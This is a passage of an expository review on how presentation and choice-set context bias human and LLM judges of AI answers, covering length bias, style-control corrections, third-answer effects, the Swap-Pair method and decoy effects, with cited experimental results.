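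Length and tone are hard to change without also changing the content. A longer version may explain a term that the shorter one doesn't. Changing "the bridge probably opened in 1932" to "the bridge opened in 1932" makes the sentence more assertive but also changes the claim.

### Pairs against single scores

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether surface features carry more weight in comparisons than in single scores. They avoided much of the difficulty with content by asking LLM judges about something a program could check. They took 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions, and simplified them so that each had a question and three format rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote answers that obeyed all three rules, and a program confirmed this. The researchers then had GPT-4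 rewrite the answers to add one of three features:

- Assertiveness: a confident, authoritative tone.
- Prolixity: dense, expert-sounding language with advanced vocabulary.
- Sycophancy: an exceptionally polite and accommodating tone.

The original and the rewrite followed the format rules equally well, so a judge assessing only format should have called them equal. The judges were two small and two large open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. For comparisons, each judge saw the pair in both orders and could declare a tie, and the researchers combined the two results. For single scores, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 7. Both prompts told the judge to assess only the format and not to let length influence the result.

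In a second experiment, the researchers used existing answers from MT-Bench, whose quality no program can check. They recorded which of two answers the judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini add one of the features to the losing answer without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the rewritten answer now won.

| Judge | Flips, pairs | Flips, single scores | Ties on matched answers, pairs | Ties on matched answers, single scores |
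|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The flip rates come from MT-Bench and are averaged over the three features. The tie rates come from the format test. On average, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of preferences based on single scores. Larger judges did no better than smaller ones.

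The flip rates for the three features were almost identical in pairs: 35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for prolixity and 34.9% for sycophancy. The similarity is odd because confidence, difficult vocabulary and politeness have little in common. But o3-mini wrote all the rewrites, and it is much stronger than most of the models that wrote the originals, which included Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Some flips may therefore reflect general improvements that any o3-mini rewrite would make. Tripathi and colleagues do not report results for neutral rewrites, which would measure this effect. This problem affects the size of both flip rates, but it does not explain why the same rewrites changed so many more verdicts in pairs.

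The prolixity result is also weaker evidence about length than its name suggests, because the rewrite instructions specified complex language rather than more words.

### Stable judgments or coarse scores

Single scores could look stable only because they are coarse. Suppose a judge would rate a plain answer 6.6 and an assertive version 6.9 if it could use decimals. On a whole-number scale, both get a 7, but in a direct comparison the same judge picks the assertive version. The judge's preference for assertiveness is the same in both formats, but rounding hides it in the single scores.

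The tie rates make this a serious possibility. A tie is the correct verdict on the matched answers, and the single scores produced one 85% to 93% of the time, but a judge that gave every answer a 7 would have produced one every time.

Scoring outputs one at a time can hide both biases and real differences. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested language models that judge speech. One judge's single scores did not change when the speech was louder, but it chose the louder version in 59% of direct comparisons. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats, with single scores from 0 to 100. On 3,662 of the pairs, the two single scores tied although the study's reference standard favored one answer. When GPT-5 compared those pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference on 78.5%,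 while guessing would have agreed on about half.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) supports a less favorable view of comparisons. GPT-4o mini's individual scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10, and GPT-4.1 mini's by 0.36, neither of which was statistically significant. Both judges still picked winners in direct comparisons, and their verdicts were often unstable on questions where the scores were nearly equal. A comparison can therefore detect a small real difference or produce a winner when there is no difference, and the verdict alone does not show which.

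Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues helps separate coarseness from a change in weight. They compared an answer that followed all three format rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B usually ranked the compliant answer higher in both pairwise judgments and single scores, especially when the other answer broke several rules. When the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, particularly if that answer broke only one or two rules, but accuracy with single scores hardly changed.

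Coarse scores cannot easily explain this. Rounding can turn a wrong ranking into a tie, but not into a correct ranking. If assertiveness had outweighed the broken rules for the judge under both formats, the single scores should also have stopped favoring the compliant answer. They still favored it, which suggests that assertiveness carried more weight in the comparison, a context effect. The evidence covers two judges, one feature and a kind of fault that is easy to check, so it may not extend to two good answers that differ in subtle ways. Coarse scores could still explain some of the gap between 35% and 9% on MT-Bench.

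### Separate and joint evaluation

Psychologists studied the same difference in format long before language models. They call it separate evaluation when people judge one option alone, and joint evaluation when people see the options side by side. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, described three cases in which people valued the lesser option more highly in separate evaluation:

- People thought someone who gave a $45 scarf was more generous than someone who gave a $55 coat. The scarf was expensive for a scarf, and the coat was cheap for a coat.
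- People valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one.
- People rated a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware above a set that had the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones.

The preference reversed in joint evaluation. Hsee argues that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but they can easily see whether a cup is full. When people see both cups, they can compare the amounts easily and so give them more weight. In an earlier experiment, Hsee asked people what they would pay for a music dictionary. When they judged the dictionaries separately, they offered more for one with 10,000 entries and an intact cover than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. When they judged the two side by side, they valued the larger dictionary more.

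The preference for the lesser option in separate evaluation is better established than its reversal in joint evaluation. When Andrew Vonasch and colleagues repeated the three 1998 experiments in 2023, people again favored the lesser option in separate evaluation every time. The results in joint evaluation were less consistent, and people showed no significant preference for the larger dinnerware set.

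Comparison helped people in Hsee's examples notice something important, such as the amount of ice cream, but it drew the LLM judges in the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues toward a tone they had no reason to consider. Hsee's explanation allows for both results, because a comparison makes any difference easier to see, whether or not it matters. An annotator reading one answer may not know whether 400 words is long for the question or whether the answer has left out a useful point, and a second answer can make both apparent. The parallel between people and LLM judges is only suggestive, since the two may respond to comparison for different reasons.

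Neither format is therefore always the better measure of preference. Side-by-side comparison is useful for finding small differences in quality. But chatbot users usually read one answer at a time, so a feature that matters only in comparison may add little to their satisfaction.

### How much length and style count with people

The most informative recent estimate for human judges comes from Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They analyzed about 115,000 English-language votes cast on Arena in the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. An LLM judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. The researchers estimated how accuracy, length, formatting, tone and the model's identity each affected the vote, holding the others fixed.

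An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, and the spread of lengths in their data implies that one standard deviation means roughly three times as many words. Answers with a perfect accuracy score won 57% of the time against answers that scored 7, which in turn won 73% of the time against answers that scored 3. Tripling the length therefore helped an answer slightly more than correcting minor inaccuracies, but much less than correcting serious ones. In log-odds, the effect of length was 0.39 and the effect of appearing on the right was 0.02.

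People also differ in what they like. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter answers, 46% dislike emoji and 42% dislike tables. An assertive tone did not help on average (−0.05 in log-odds), but the estimated spread implies that about 45% of users favor it. These percentages come from a fitted distribution of tastes. The researchers did not follow individual voters, so some of the spread may come from individuals whose preferences change from day to day.

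Assertiveness has a weak average effect, but it can still do harm by distorting judgments about facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking and colleagues found that assertive writing made annotators underestimate the number of factual errors in an answer. An annotator who doesn't prefer a confident tone may still believe a false claim because of it.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and found a smaller effect of length than the Arena study did. In a model that included formatting, length and language together, a one-standard-deviation difference in length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, enough to turn an even contest into 52 to 48. Bold text raised the odds by 11.0% and varied vocabulary by 16.8%. The effect of length was much larger among short answers (44.6%) than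 among long ones (6.3%). These figures are not directly comparable with those from Arena, because the two studies measured length on different scales and controlled for different things.

The French votes may also show a context effect. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. Someone who has seen a model follow instructions and respond to corrections may rely less on how its answer looks. But voters chose whether to continue, so the people and questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

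Raw win rates show a larger gap. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than its rival, and 20% when it was 2,000 shorter. These figures do not control for which models wrote the answers or how good they were. Scale AI also found that people favored answers that took longer to load. Loading time is part of the presentation, so if waiting itself causes the preference, it is a context effect in the strict sense. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

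### How much length counts with LLM judges

Length bias was one of the first faults that researchers reported in LLM judges, but it is now weak or absent in some of the better ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for wordier items in cheap models and none in the most capable ones.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, had GPT-5.2 rank the answers that five versions of a Llama model gave to each of 3,000 questions, and had it rank each set five times. They split the rankings into 149,290 pairs, and the longer answer won 53.7% of them. This mild lean may not be a bias, since the longer answers could have been slightly better. The pairs also come from rankings of five answers, so the figure might be different if GPT-5.2 saw only two at a time.

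In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), people and language models gave single scores to answers about software code. Compared with people, the language models tended to give longer answers higher scores, but length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between the two sets of scores.

Few of these studies held content fixed, so they cannot show that people now have a stronger length bias than the best LLM judges. But they show that a developer should measure a particular judge's bias before correcting for it.

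### How a length correction works

The usual correction adds length to the Bradley–Terry model as a covariate, which is a measured quantity that helps to predict the outcome. Arena's version, which it calls style control, dates from 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, define the length difference as

Δ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

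Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20 tokens, as do answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but Δ is −0.02 for the first pair and −0.33 for the second. The log-odds that A beats B are the difference between the two models' scores plus γ × Δ. Li and colleagues added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most.

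Suppose model A's answer has 650 tokens and model B's has 350, so that Δ is 0.3, and A wins 65% of such comparisons. When the lengths are reversed, A wins 50%. In log-odds, these win rates are 0.62 and 0. The midpoint, 0.31, is the estimated gap between the models at equal length, equivalent to a win rate of 58%. The remaining 0.31 is the effect of length, so γ is about 1. If A writes the longer answer four times out of five, its raw win rate is 62%, and correcting for length lowers it by four percentage points.

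The calculation resembles the one for a position term, except that an experimenter can assign positions at random, whereas the length of an answer depends on the model. A's 650-token answers may win more often because they include a step that its 350-token answers leave out. The votes would look the same, but A would deserve the four points. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a worked explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* states more generally that comparisons alone cannot separate quality from a judge's taste in presentation, so any correction depends on an additional assumption.

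Fradkin and colleagues controlled for accuracy, which partly separates the effect of length from that of quality. Longer answers still had an advantage in their analysis, but some of it may be a reward for completeness, since a short answer can be accurate but incomplete.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether corrected rankings agree better with seven benchmarks that measure ability without votes, as they should if the corrections mainly remove bias. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with all seven. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after also correcting for length and language. Each comparison included only 10 to 38 models, and none of the changes from the formatting correction was statistically clear. The results do not support the idea that this correction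 reveals a model's true ability, though they do not show that it does harm either.

In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues applied a length correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, and its correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction brought the LLM judge closer to Arena's human voters, but those voters also favor longer answers, so the higher correlation doesn't show that they were wrong to do so.

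Whether a leaderboard corrects for style can greatly change an individual model's rank. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. In Scale AI's ranking, correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th. A correction that suits one kind of question may not suit another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site made the uncorrected ranking the default again for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

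A correction makes more sense for a ranking of accuracy than for a ranking of what people like, although testing accuracy directly would be better. A randomized experiment could show how much of the effect comes from presentation alone. Formatting is the easiest place to start, because a website can show some voters a text with bold type and headings and show others the same text without them. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials. In September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment and recommended that leaderboards publish the raw and corrected rankings side by side.

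## How a third answer changes the verdict between two

An answer's position and length can sway a judge who sees only two answers. A third answer can also change the verdict between those two, and much of the data that developers store as pairs comes from judges who saw three or more answers.

### How third answers enter pair data

The rankings behind InstructGPT are the best-known case. An annotator who ranked nine answers judged each pair with the other seven in view, but the pairs carry no record of those seven. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, to limit overfitting, the researchers kept all the pairs from one ranking in a single training step and divided the penalty by the number of pairs. Lambert explains that this also stops prompts with many answers from dominating the training. It changes how much each pair counts, but not which answer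 the annotator ranked higher.

Splitting a ranking into pairs doesn't distort the comparisons if Luce's axiom holds. Suppose an annotator picks the best of nine answers, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on, with each answer's underlying score unchanged throughout. A then ranks above B with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for a direct comparison. If the axiom fails, the pairs record how A and B ranked alongside those seven other answers, which may differ from how they would compare directly.

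UltraFeedback, a widely used training dataset, has four answers to each prompt from different models, with scores from GPT-4. According to the 2025 paper *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, developers turn these into pairs by labeling the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Suppose answer A gets the top score 40% of the time and answer B 20%. Whichever of them is on top has a one-in-three chance of being paired with the other, so A beats B in the dataset twice as often as B beats A. Under Luce's axiom, a direct comparison would give the same 2 to 1 odds. If the axiom doesn't hold, the reward model learns odds from sets of four answers that may be wrong for a comparison between two.

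In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four models' answers on one screen, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation alone, giving two answers per turn. Kirk and colleagues note that such ratings can be converted to rankings, and *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the dataset to study how models can learn individual people's preferences. Someone who has just read three poor answers may rate a fourth more generously, so the slider may not measure each answer separately.

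LLM judges can also choose from a list, and some reward models now read a whole list at once. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, join all the candidate answers into one text and train a model to score them in a single pass. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% with one base model, and from 63.0% to 65.1% with another. But each score can now depend on the answers that come before it, because the model processes text in one direction. An answer added at the start can change all the other scores, while one added at the end cannot change any of them. Yang and colleagues shuffle the answers during training to discourage a preference for any position.

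Many leaderboards compare every model with one fixed baseline model. The judge sees only two answers at a time, but the ranking of model A against model B depends on how each did against the baseline.

InstructGPT's annotators and PRISM's participants judged whole sets of answers, and there is no record of how they would have judged any two of those answers alone. So none of these practices shows that the extra answers changed anyone's verdict. The experiments that do vary the third answer use LLM judges.

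### Swapping the third answer

In a test on UltraFeedback, Tripathi and colleagues gave a judge answers A, B and C to rank, then replaced C with D, another answer to the same prompt. They counted a reversal if A and B changed places in the ranking. The judge always saw A before B, so a change in presentation order could not explain a reversal.

| Judge | Reversals, third answer last | Reversals, third answer first |
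|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The test has a weak control for noise, because the researchers do not report how often A and B changed places when the judge saw the same three answers twice. A judge that put the better answer ahead 91% of the time, whatever the third answer was, would produce a reversal rate of 17% by chance alone, and one that did so 96% of the time would produce a rate of 7%. Reversals were more common when the third answer came first, before both A and B. This suggests that its text matters, but moving it also changes the positions of A and B.

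### Sen's condition α

A third answer can change a verdict for a good reason, so a stricter test adds an answer that the judge itself rates worse than both A and B.

Under condition α (alpha), a rule the economist Amartya Sen formulated in 1971, an option that wins in a large set must also win in any smaller set that contains it. Suppose A wins among A, B and C, and someone adds D. Either A or D should then win. If B wins instead, the chooser has broken the condition, because B lost in the smaller set.

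Condition α concerns winners, while independence and regularity concern shares of choices, so a small shift in shares can change the winner. If a judge chooses A 51% of the time and B 49%, and adding D changes these shares to 45% and 48%, the most likely winner switches from A to B. Independence also fails, but regularity holds because neither share rose.

### Fifty worse images

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, tested condition α on models that judge images. They asked which of several AI-generated images best matched a prompt and had the highest quality. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B confidently picked image A from a set of three. The researchers added an image made for a different prompt, which the same judge had rated 1.1 out of 10 on its own, and the judge picked B with near certainty. B's chance of being chosen had risen, so this example breaks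 regularity as well. The researchers selected it as an illustration, and the main experiment measured how common such changes are:

1. They took 300 prompts, each with nine images that people had ranked. The top three became A, B and C.
2. They looked for images that the judge considered worse than A and B. Each had to score at least one point lower than both when rated alone, and lose to both in direct comparisons in either order.
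3. They added up to fifty of these losing images to the set, one at a time, and checked whether the winner was always the same.
4. As a control, they repeated the third step with near-identical copies of a single losing image, which differed only in slight changes to compression, position and brightness.

The control is essential because, if A and B are nearly tied, fifty attempts will probably change the winner at least once, even if the added images are practically the same. Subtracting the control rate leaves the rate of changes that depend on what the added image shows.

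| Judge | Winner varied, losing images | Winner varied, near-identical copies | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 |

The excess was between 22 and 31 points for all five judges. The added images almost never won, so nearly all the changes were among A, B and C. The screening questions asked about errors and fit to the prompt, while the main question also asked about overall quality, so an image could fail the screening but still do well on the main question. This seems to have been rare, since the added image lost every comparison in 99.6% of cases when Chang and colleagues later compared the images in pairs using the main question.

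These figures describe the effect of fifty attempts and would be smaller with fewer. With any three losing images, the winner changed in 16.0% of sets for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 4.4% for three copies. The effect also depends on how close the contest is. When the original three images were those people had ranked first, fifth and ninth, the excess for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22.4 to 8.8 percentage points.

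The effect also appears with text. Qwen3-VL-8B ranked three written answers to each of 486 questions about images, and the researchers varied a losing answer. The winner changed on 45.9% of the questions, compared with 9.7% for the control. This evidence is stronger because it includes the control that the UltraFeedback swap lacked, although it covers only one judge.

### A single addition

Adding one losing image changed the judges' choice among A, B and C about as often as adding one of the near-identical copies. Compared with its verdict on A, B and C alone, Qwen3-VL-8B's winner among the three changed in 26.8% of sets with a losing image added, 26.2% with a copy and 22.4% with a plain grey square. For the other four judges, a losing image changed the winner at most four percentage points more often than a grey square did.

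These results are consistent if the presence of a fourth image and its content have separate effects. Adding any image changes the prompt and can tip a close decision. Fifty near-identical copies mostly tip it the same way, so the winner rarely varies among them, while fifty different images tip it in different ways. Fifty ordinary images that had passed no screening changed the winner among the original three about as often as the losing images did, so being worse does not make an image more disruptive. The screening still matters because, without it, someone could defend the changed verdicts by arguing that the added image deserved to affect the decision.

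Chang and colleagues also tested whether adding a losing image could make a chosen image win. For each set, they randomly chose one of the two images that had not won and counted how often adding a losing image or a copy made it the winner. A single losing image worked no more often than a single copy. With fifty attempts, losing images succeeded in about nine or ten percentage points more sets than copies did. The experiment therefore shows that verdicts depend on the choice set, but not which way a given third answer will shift them. Predicting the direction requires a third answer designed to resemble one of the two or make it look better, as in experiments on the decoy effect.

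Images that changed one judge's verdict were somewhat more likely to change another's. The researchers took up to three of the most effective images for Qwen3-VL-8B in each set and showed them to Qwen3-VL-32B. At least one changed the larger model's winner in 24.0% of sets, compared with 15.2% for the same number of random losing images. In the same test on Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 3.3 points and could have been chance. But Claude Opus 5.5 often changed its answer when the researchers simply repeated the question, which would have hidden a moderate effect, so the result does not show that it is immune.

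### Why changing the order does not solve it

Asking in several orders reduces position effects, but it did not remove the excess that Chang and colleagues measured. They rotated the four images through all four places and averaged the judge's probabilities. The excess fell from 31.1 to 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and rose slightly, from 22.4 to 24.7, for Qwen3-VL-32B. Every rotation still contains the added image, so averaging cannot cancel its influence. Most of the excess also remained after correcting for the judge's preference for particular answer labels, and after preventing the model from using one image when processing another.

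This effect also matters for training. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model produces a group of outputs for one prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the rewards come from a judge's ranking of the group, one poor output can affect how the others fare. Chang and colleagues kept seven images from a group of eight and replaced the eighth with other images that lost to all seven. The share of groups in which the judge's favorite among the seven depended on the eighth was 17.6 percentage points higher than when the replacements were near-identical copies.

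### Comparing two at a time

The remedy that worked was to show the judge only two images at a time. Chang and colleagues' method, Swap-Pair, presents every pair in both orders and adds one image's log-odds from the two orders to get its margin. A constant position term cancels in this sum, as it does in averaged log-odds. An image beats the other if its margin is positive.

The pairwise results must still produce one winner, which is harder than it sounds because they can form a cycle. Chang and colleagues give an example with three candidates:

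- A beats B by a margin of 0.5.
- B beats C by a margin of 3.
- C beats A by a margin of 3.

Each candidate has one win. To break the tie, we add up each candidate's margins, counting losses as negative. B gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, C gets 3 − 3 = 0, and A gets 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so B wins.

Adding a fourth answer, D, which loses to A and B but beats C, changes the winner from B to A. A now has two wins, over B and D. B also has two, over C and D, while C and D have one each. A wins the tie with B because it beat B by 0.5. The margins between the original three have not changed. The fault lies in counting wins, because D's loss to A gave A the extra win that put it ahead of C.

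Swap-Pair avoids this with the cover rule, which comes from the theory of tournaments and voting. One candidate covers another if it beats that candidate and everything that candidate beats. Here B covers D, because B beats both D and C, the only candidate that D beats. The rule removes all covered candidates, repeats this until no covered candidates remain, and then counts wins. Removing D leaves A, B and C, and B wins as before.

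Chang and colleagues prove that adding a covered candidate never changes the winner as long as the margins between the others stay fixed. Showing only two images at a time keeps them fixed. But adding a candidate D may change the winner if D beats the current winner and no other candidate covers D. The cover rule also does not remove the cycle, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce.

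With Swap-Pair, the excess fell to between 0 and 1.4 points for the five judges. To test whether Swap-Pair also picked better images, the researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B choose the best of eight images in 256 groups and scored the choices with HPSv2.1, a separate model trained on human preferences. In the table, 0% means the choices were no better than random, and 100% means they were always the images HPSv2.1 rates highest. The last column uses human ratings instead, with nine images per prompt.

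| Method | Questions per group of eight | Gain, HPSv2.1 | Gain, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each image alone | 8 | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| Pick from one list | 1 | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| Pick from a list, average eight orders | 8 | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| Pairs in one order, count wins | 28 | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Pairs in both orders, count votes | 56 | 56.1% | 35.1% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2% | 38.0% |

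Adding the log-odds from the two orders seems to matter more than the rule for combining pairs, since a method that keeps only the two votes has to call a tie whenever they disagree. Only 4.3% of the groups contained a cycle, and counting wins with the same summed margins gave 62.7%, so most of the improvement does not come from the cover rule.

The main drawback of comparing images in pairs is the time it takes. Eight images form 28 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders takes 56 questions. This took 4.93 seconds per group, compared with 0.22 seconds for a single list. Fewer questions are enough when only the winner matters, because an image that beats all seven others must win, and confirming that takes 14 questions. Starting with the judge's pick from a list and switching to a stronger candidate whenever one turned up would have found the same winners with an average of 24.3 questions.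 Training needs a score for every image, so it still requires all 56.

### The choice of baseline

With 22 models, comparing every model with one baseline takes 21 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 231. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of baseline would make no difference apart from noise, because the product rule gives the odds of A against B from each model's odds against the baseline.

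LLM judges' preferences are not always transitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model with GPT-4 Turbo. They looked for prompts on which a judge's preferences among three models' answers were inconsistent, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23% of prompts, close to the 25% expected from choosing at random within each pair. Position effects caused some but not all of the inconsistency.

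Averaged over all prompts, the win rates of 20 models contained no cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent with each other, so the ranking depended on which model was the baseline. Comparing all the models with each other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

A larger study, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), measured how much the baseline matters. It used 22 models' answers to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five LLM judges compared every pair of models on every prompt, which gave 866,250 comparisons. The researchers then took each model in turn as the baseline, ranked the models using only the comparisons with that baseline, and checked each ranking against Arena's human ranking.

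They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Depending on the judge, τ was between 0.18 and 0.31 lower with the worst baseline than with the best, which means that the ranking made with the worst baseline put an extra 9% to 15% of model pairs in the opposite order from people's ranking. The choice of judge mattered about as much. When the judges compared all pairs, τ was 0.18 lower with the worst judge than with the best.

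The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the group, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts don't show which of the others is better.

This loss of information would occur even with a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose A's score is 0.5 and B's is 0. A wins 62% of the time and B wins 50% against a baseline that also scores 0, a gap that is easy to detect with 750 prompts. A wins 2.9% and B wins 1.8% against a baseline that scores 4, and that gap could easily be due to chance. A poor ranking from an extreme baseline is therefore not evidence of a context effect on its own. The inconsistent preferences that Xu, Ruis and colleagues found are better evidence, because a judge with fixed preferences and no noise would never have them.

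More prompts help with the first problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that it takes 617 informative prompts to detect a model that wins 55% of them. With o3 as the baseline, only 45% of prompts were informative for an average pair of models, so the benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice its actual size. With o3 Mini, the most informative baseline, the share was 61% and about 1,010 prompts would be enough.

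They recommend comparing all pairs when there are three models or fewer, since this requires no more comparisons than adding an outside baseline. For a longer ranking, they suggest choosing a baseline from the middle of the group and trying it on a few prompts first. Similarly, the InstructGPT researchers chose their baseline in 2022 because its performance was near the middle of the models they were testing. A baseline chosen this way becomes less useful as stronger models join a leaderboard, because it drifts toward the bottom.

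## The decoy effect and the compromise effect

In the image experiments by Chang and colleagues, adding a losing image often changed the winner, but nobody could predict which image would benefit. The decoy effect and the compromise effect each predict which of two options will gain, based on where a third option stands relative to them.

### Two additions to one pair

Suppose annotators care about two qualities in an answer, accuracy and brevity, each scored from 0 to 10. Answer A scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for brevity, written (9, 4), and answer B scores (6, 8). A is more accurate and B is shorter, so an annotator could reasonably prefer either.

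Answer D scores (8, 3). It is worse than A on both counts, so A dominates it. B does not dominate D, because D is more accurate than B. The decoy effect occurs when adding D to the choice set makes judges choose A over B more often. D is the decoy, A is the target and B is the competitor. A decoy at (5, 7) would swap the roles of A and B, because B dominates it and A does not.

To illustrate the compromise effect, we can replace D with an extreme answer, E, which scores (10, 2). No answer in this set dominates another, but A is now in the middle because E is more accurate and longer, while B is less accurate and shorter. The compromise effect is the resulting increase in how often A is chosen. An extreme answer on the other side, such as (4, 10), would put B in the middle instead.

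Both predictions contradict the similarity effect, under which A would lose more choices than B because D and E are both closer to A.

### When each effect breaks regularity

The percentages below are invented. They show that either effect can break independence of irrelevant alternatives alone, or regularity as well.

| Choice set | A | B | Third answer | Odds of A to B | Independence | Regularity |
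|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 50% | 50% | – | 1.0 | – | – |
| D added, small decoy effect | 49% | 46% | 5% | 1.1 | fails | holds |
| D added, larger decoy effect | 57% | 41% | 2% | 1.4 | fails | fails |
| E added, moderate compromise effect | 45% | 35% | 20% | 1.3 | fails | holds |
| E added, large compromise effect | 55% | 30% | 15% | 1.8 | fails | fails |

Regularity fails only in the rows where A's share rises above the 50% it had in the pair.

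A decoy is useful for testing regularity because hardly anyone chooses it. If nobody does, the shares of A and B still add up to 100%, so any gain for A over B also raises A's share. People choose an extreme answer, E, more often. If E takes 20% of choices, A can gain on B and still end up with a smaller share than before, so a compromise effect often violates independence but not regularity.

### The first decoy experiment

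In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) then reported an experiment that contradicted it. The researchers asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each question listed two or three options, with two numbers for each. In one question, a beer with a quality rating of 50 cost $1.80 for a six-pack, and its competitor, rated 70, cost $2.60.

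The researchers placed the decoy in four positions. Some decoys tied with the target in one respect and were worse only in the other, so the target still dominated them. The table shows the four positions in the AI example, with A as the target.

| How the decoy compares with the target | Equivalent decoy for A | Target's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Worse where the target is weak | (9, 3) | 13 points |
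| Much worse where the target is weak | (9, 2) | 13 points |
| Worse where the target is strong | (8, 4) | 4 points |
| Worse in both respects | (8, 3) | 8 points |

Adding the decoy to the pair raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points across all products and positions. The share rose in 18 of 24 cases, which violates regularity. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Only 33 to 40 students saw each decoy, so a single result like this has a standard error of about eight points. The average is much more reliable.

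Two weeks later, 93 of the students answered the same questions without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. This three-point difference is much smaller than the nine-point difference between separate groups of students. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier choices. Of the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor, 63% switched in the direction the decoy effect predicts.

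### Middle options

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) repeated the decoy test and introduced the compromise effect. In his main choice experiment, 372 marketing students chose from sets of products with two numerical attributes. Different students saw different versions of each set, so no student saw the same pair both with and without its decoy.

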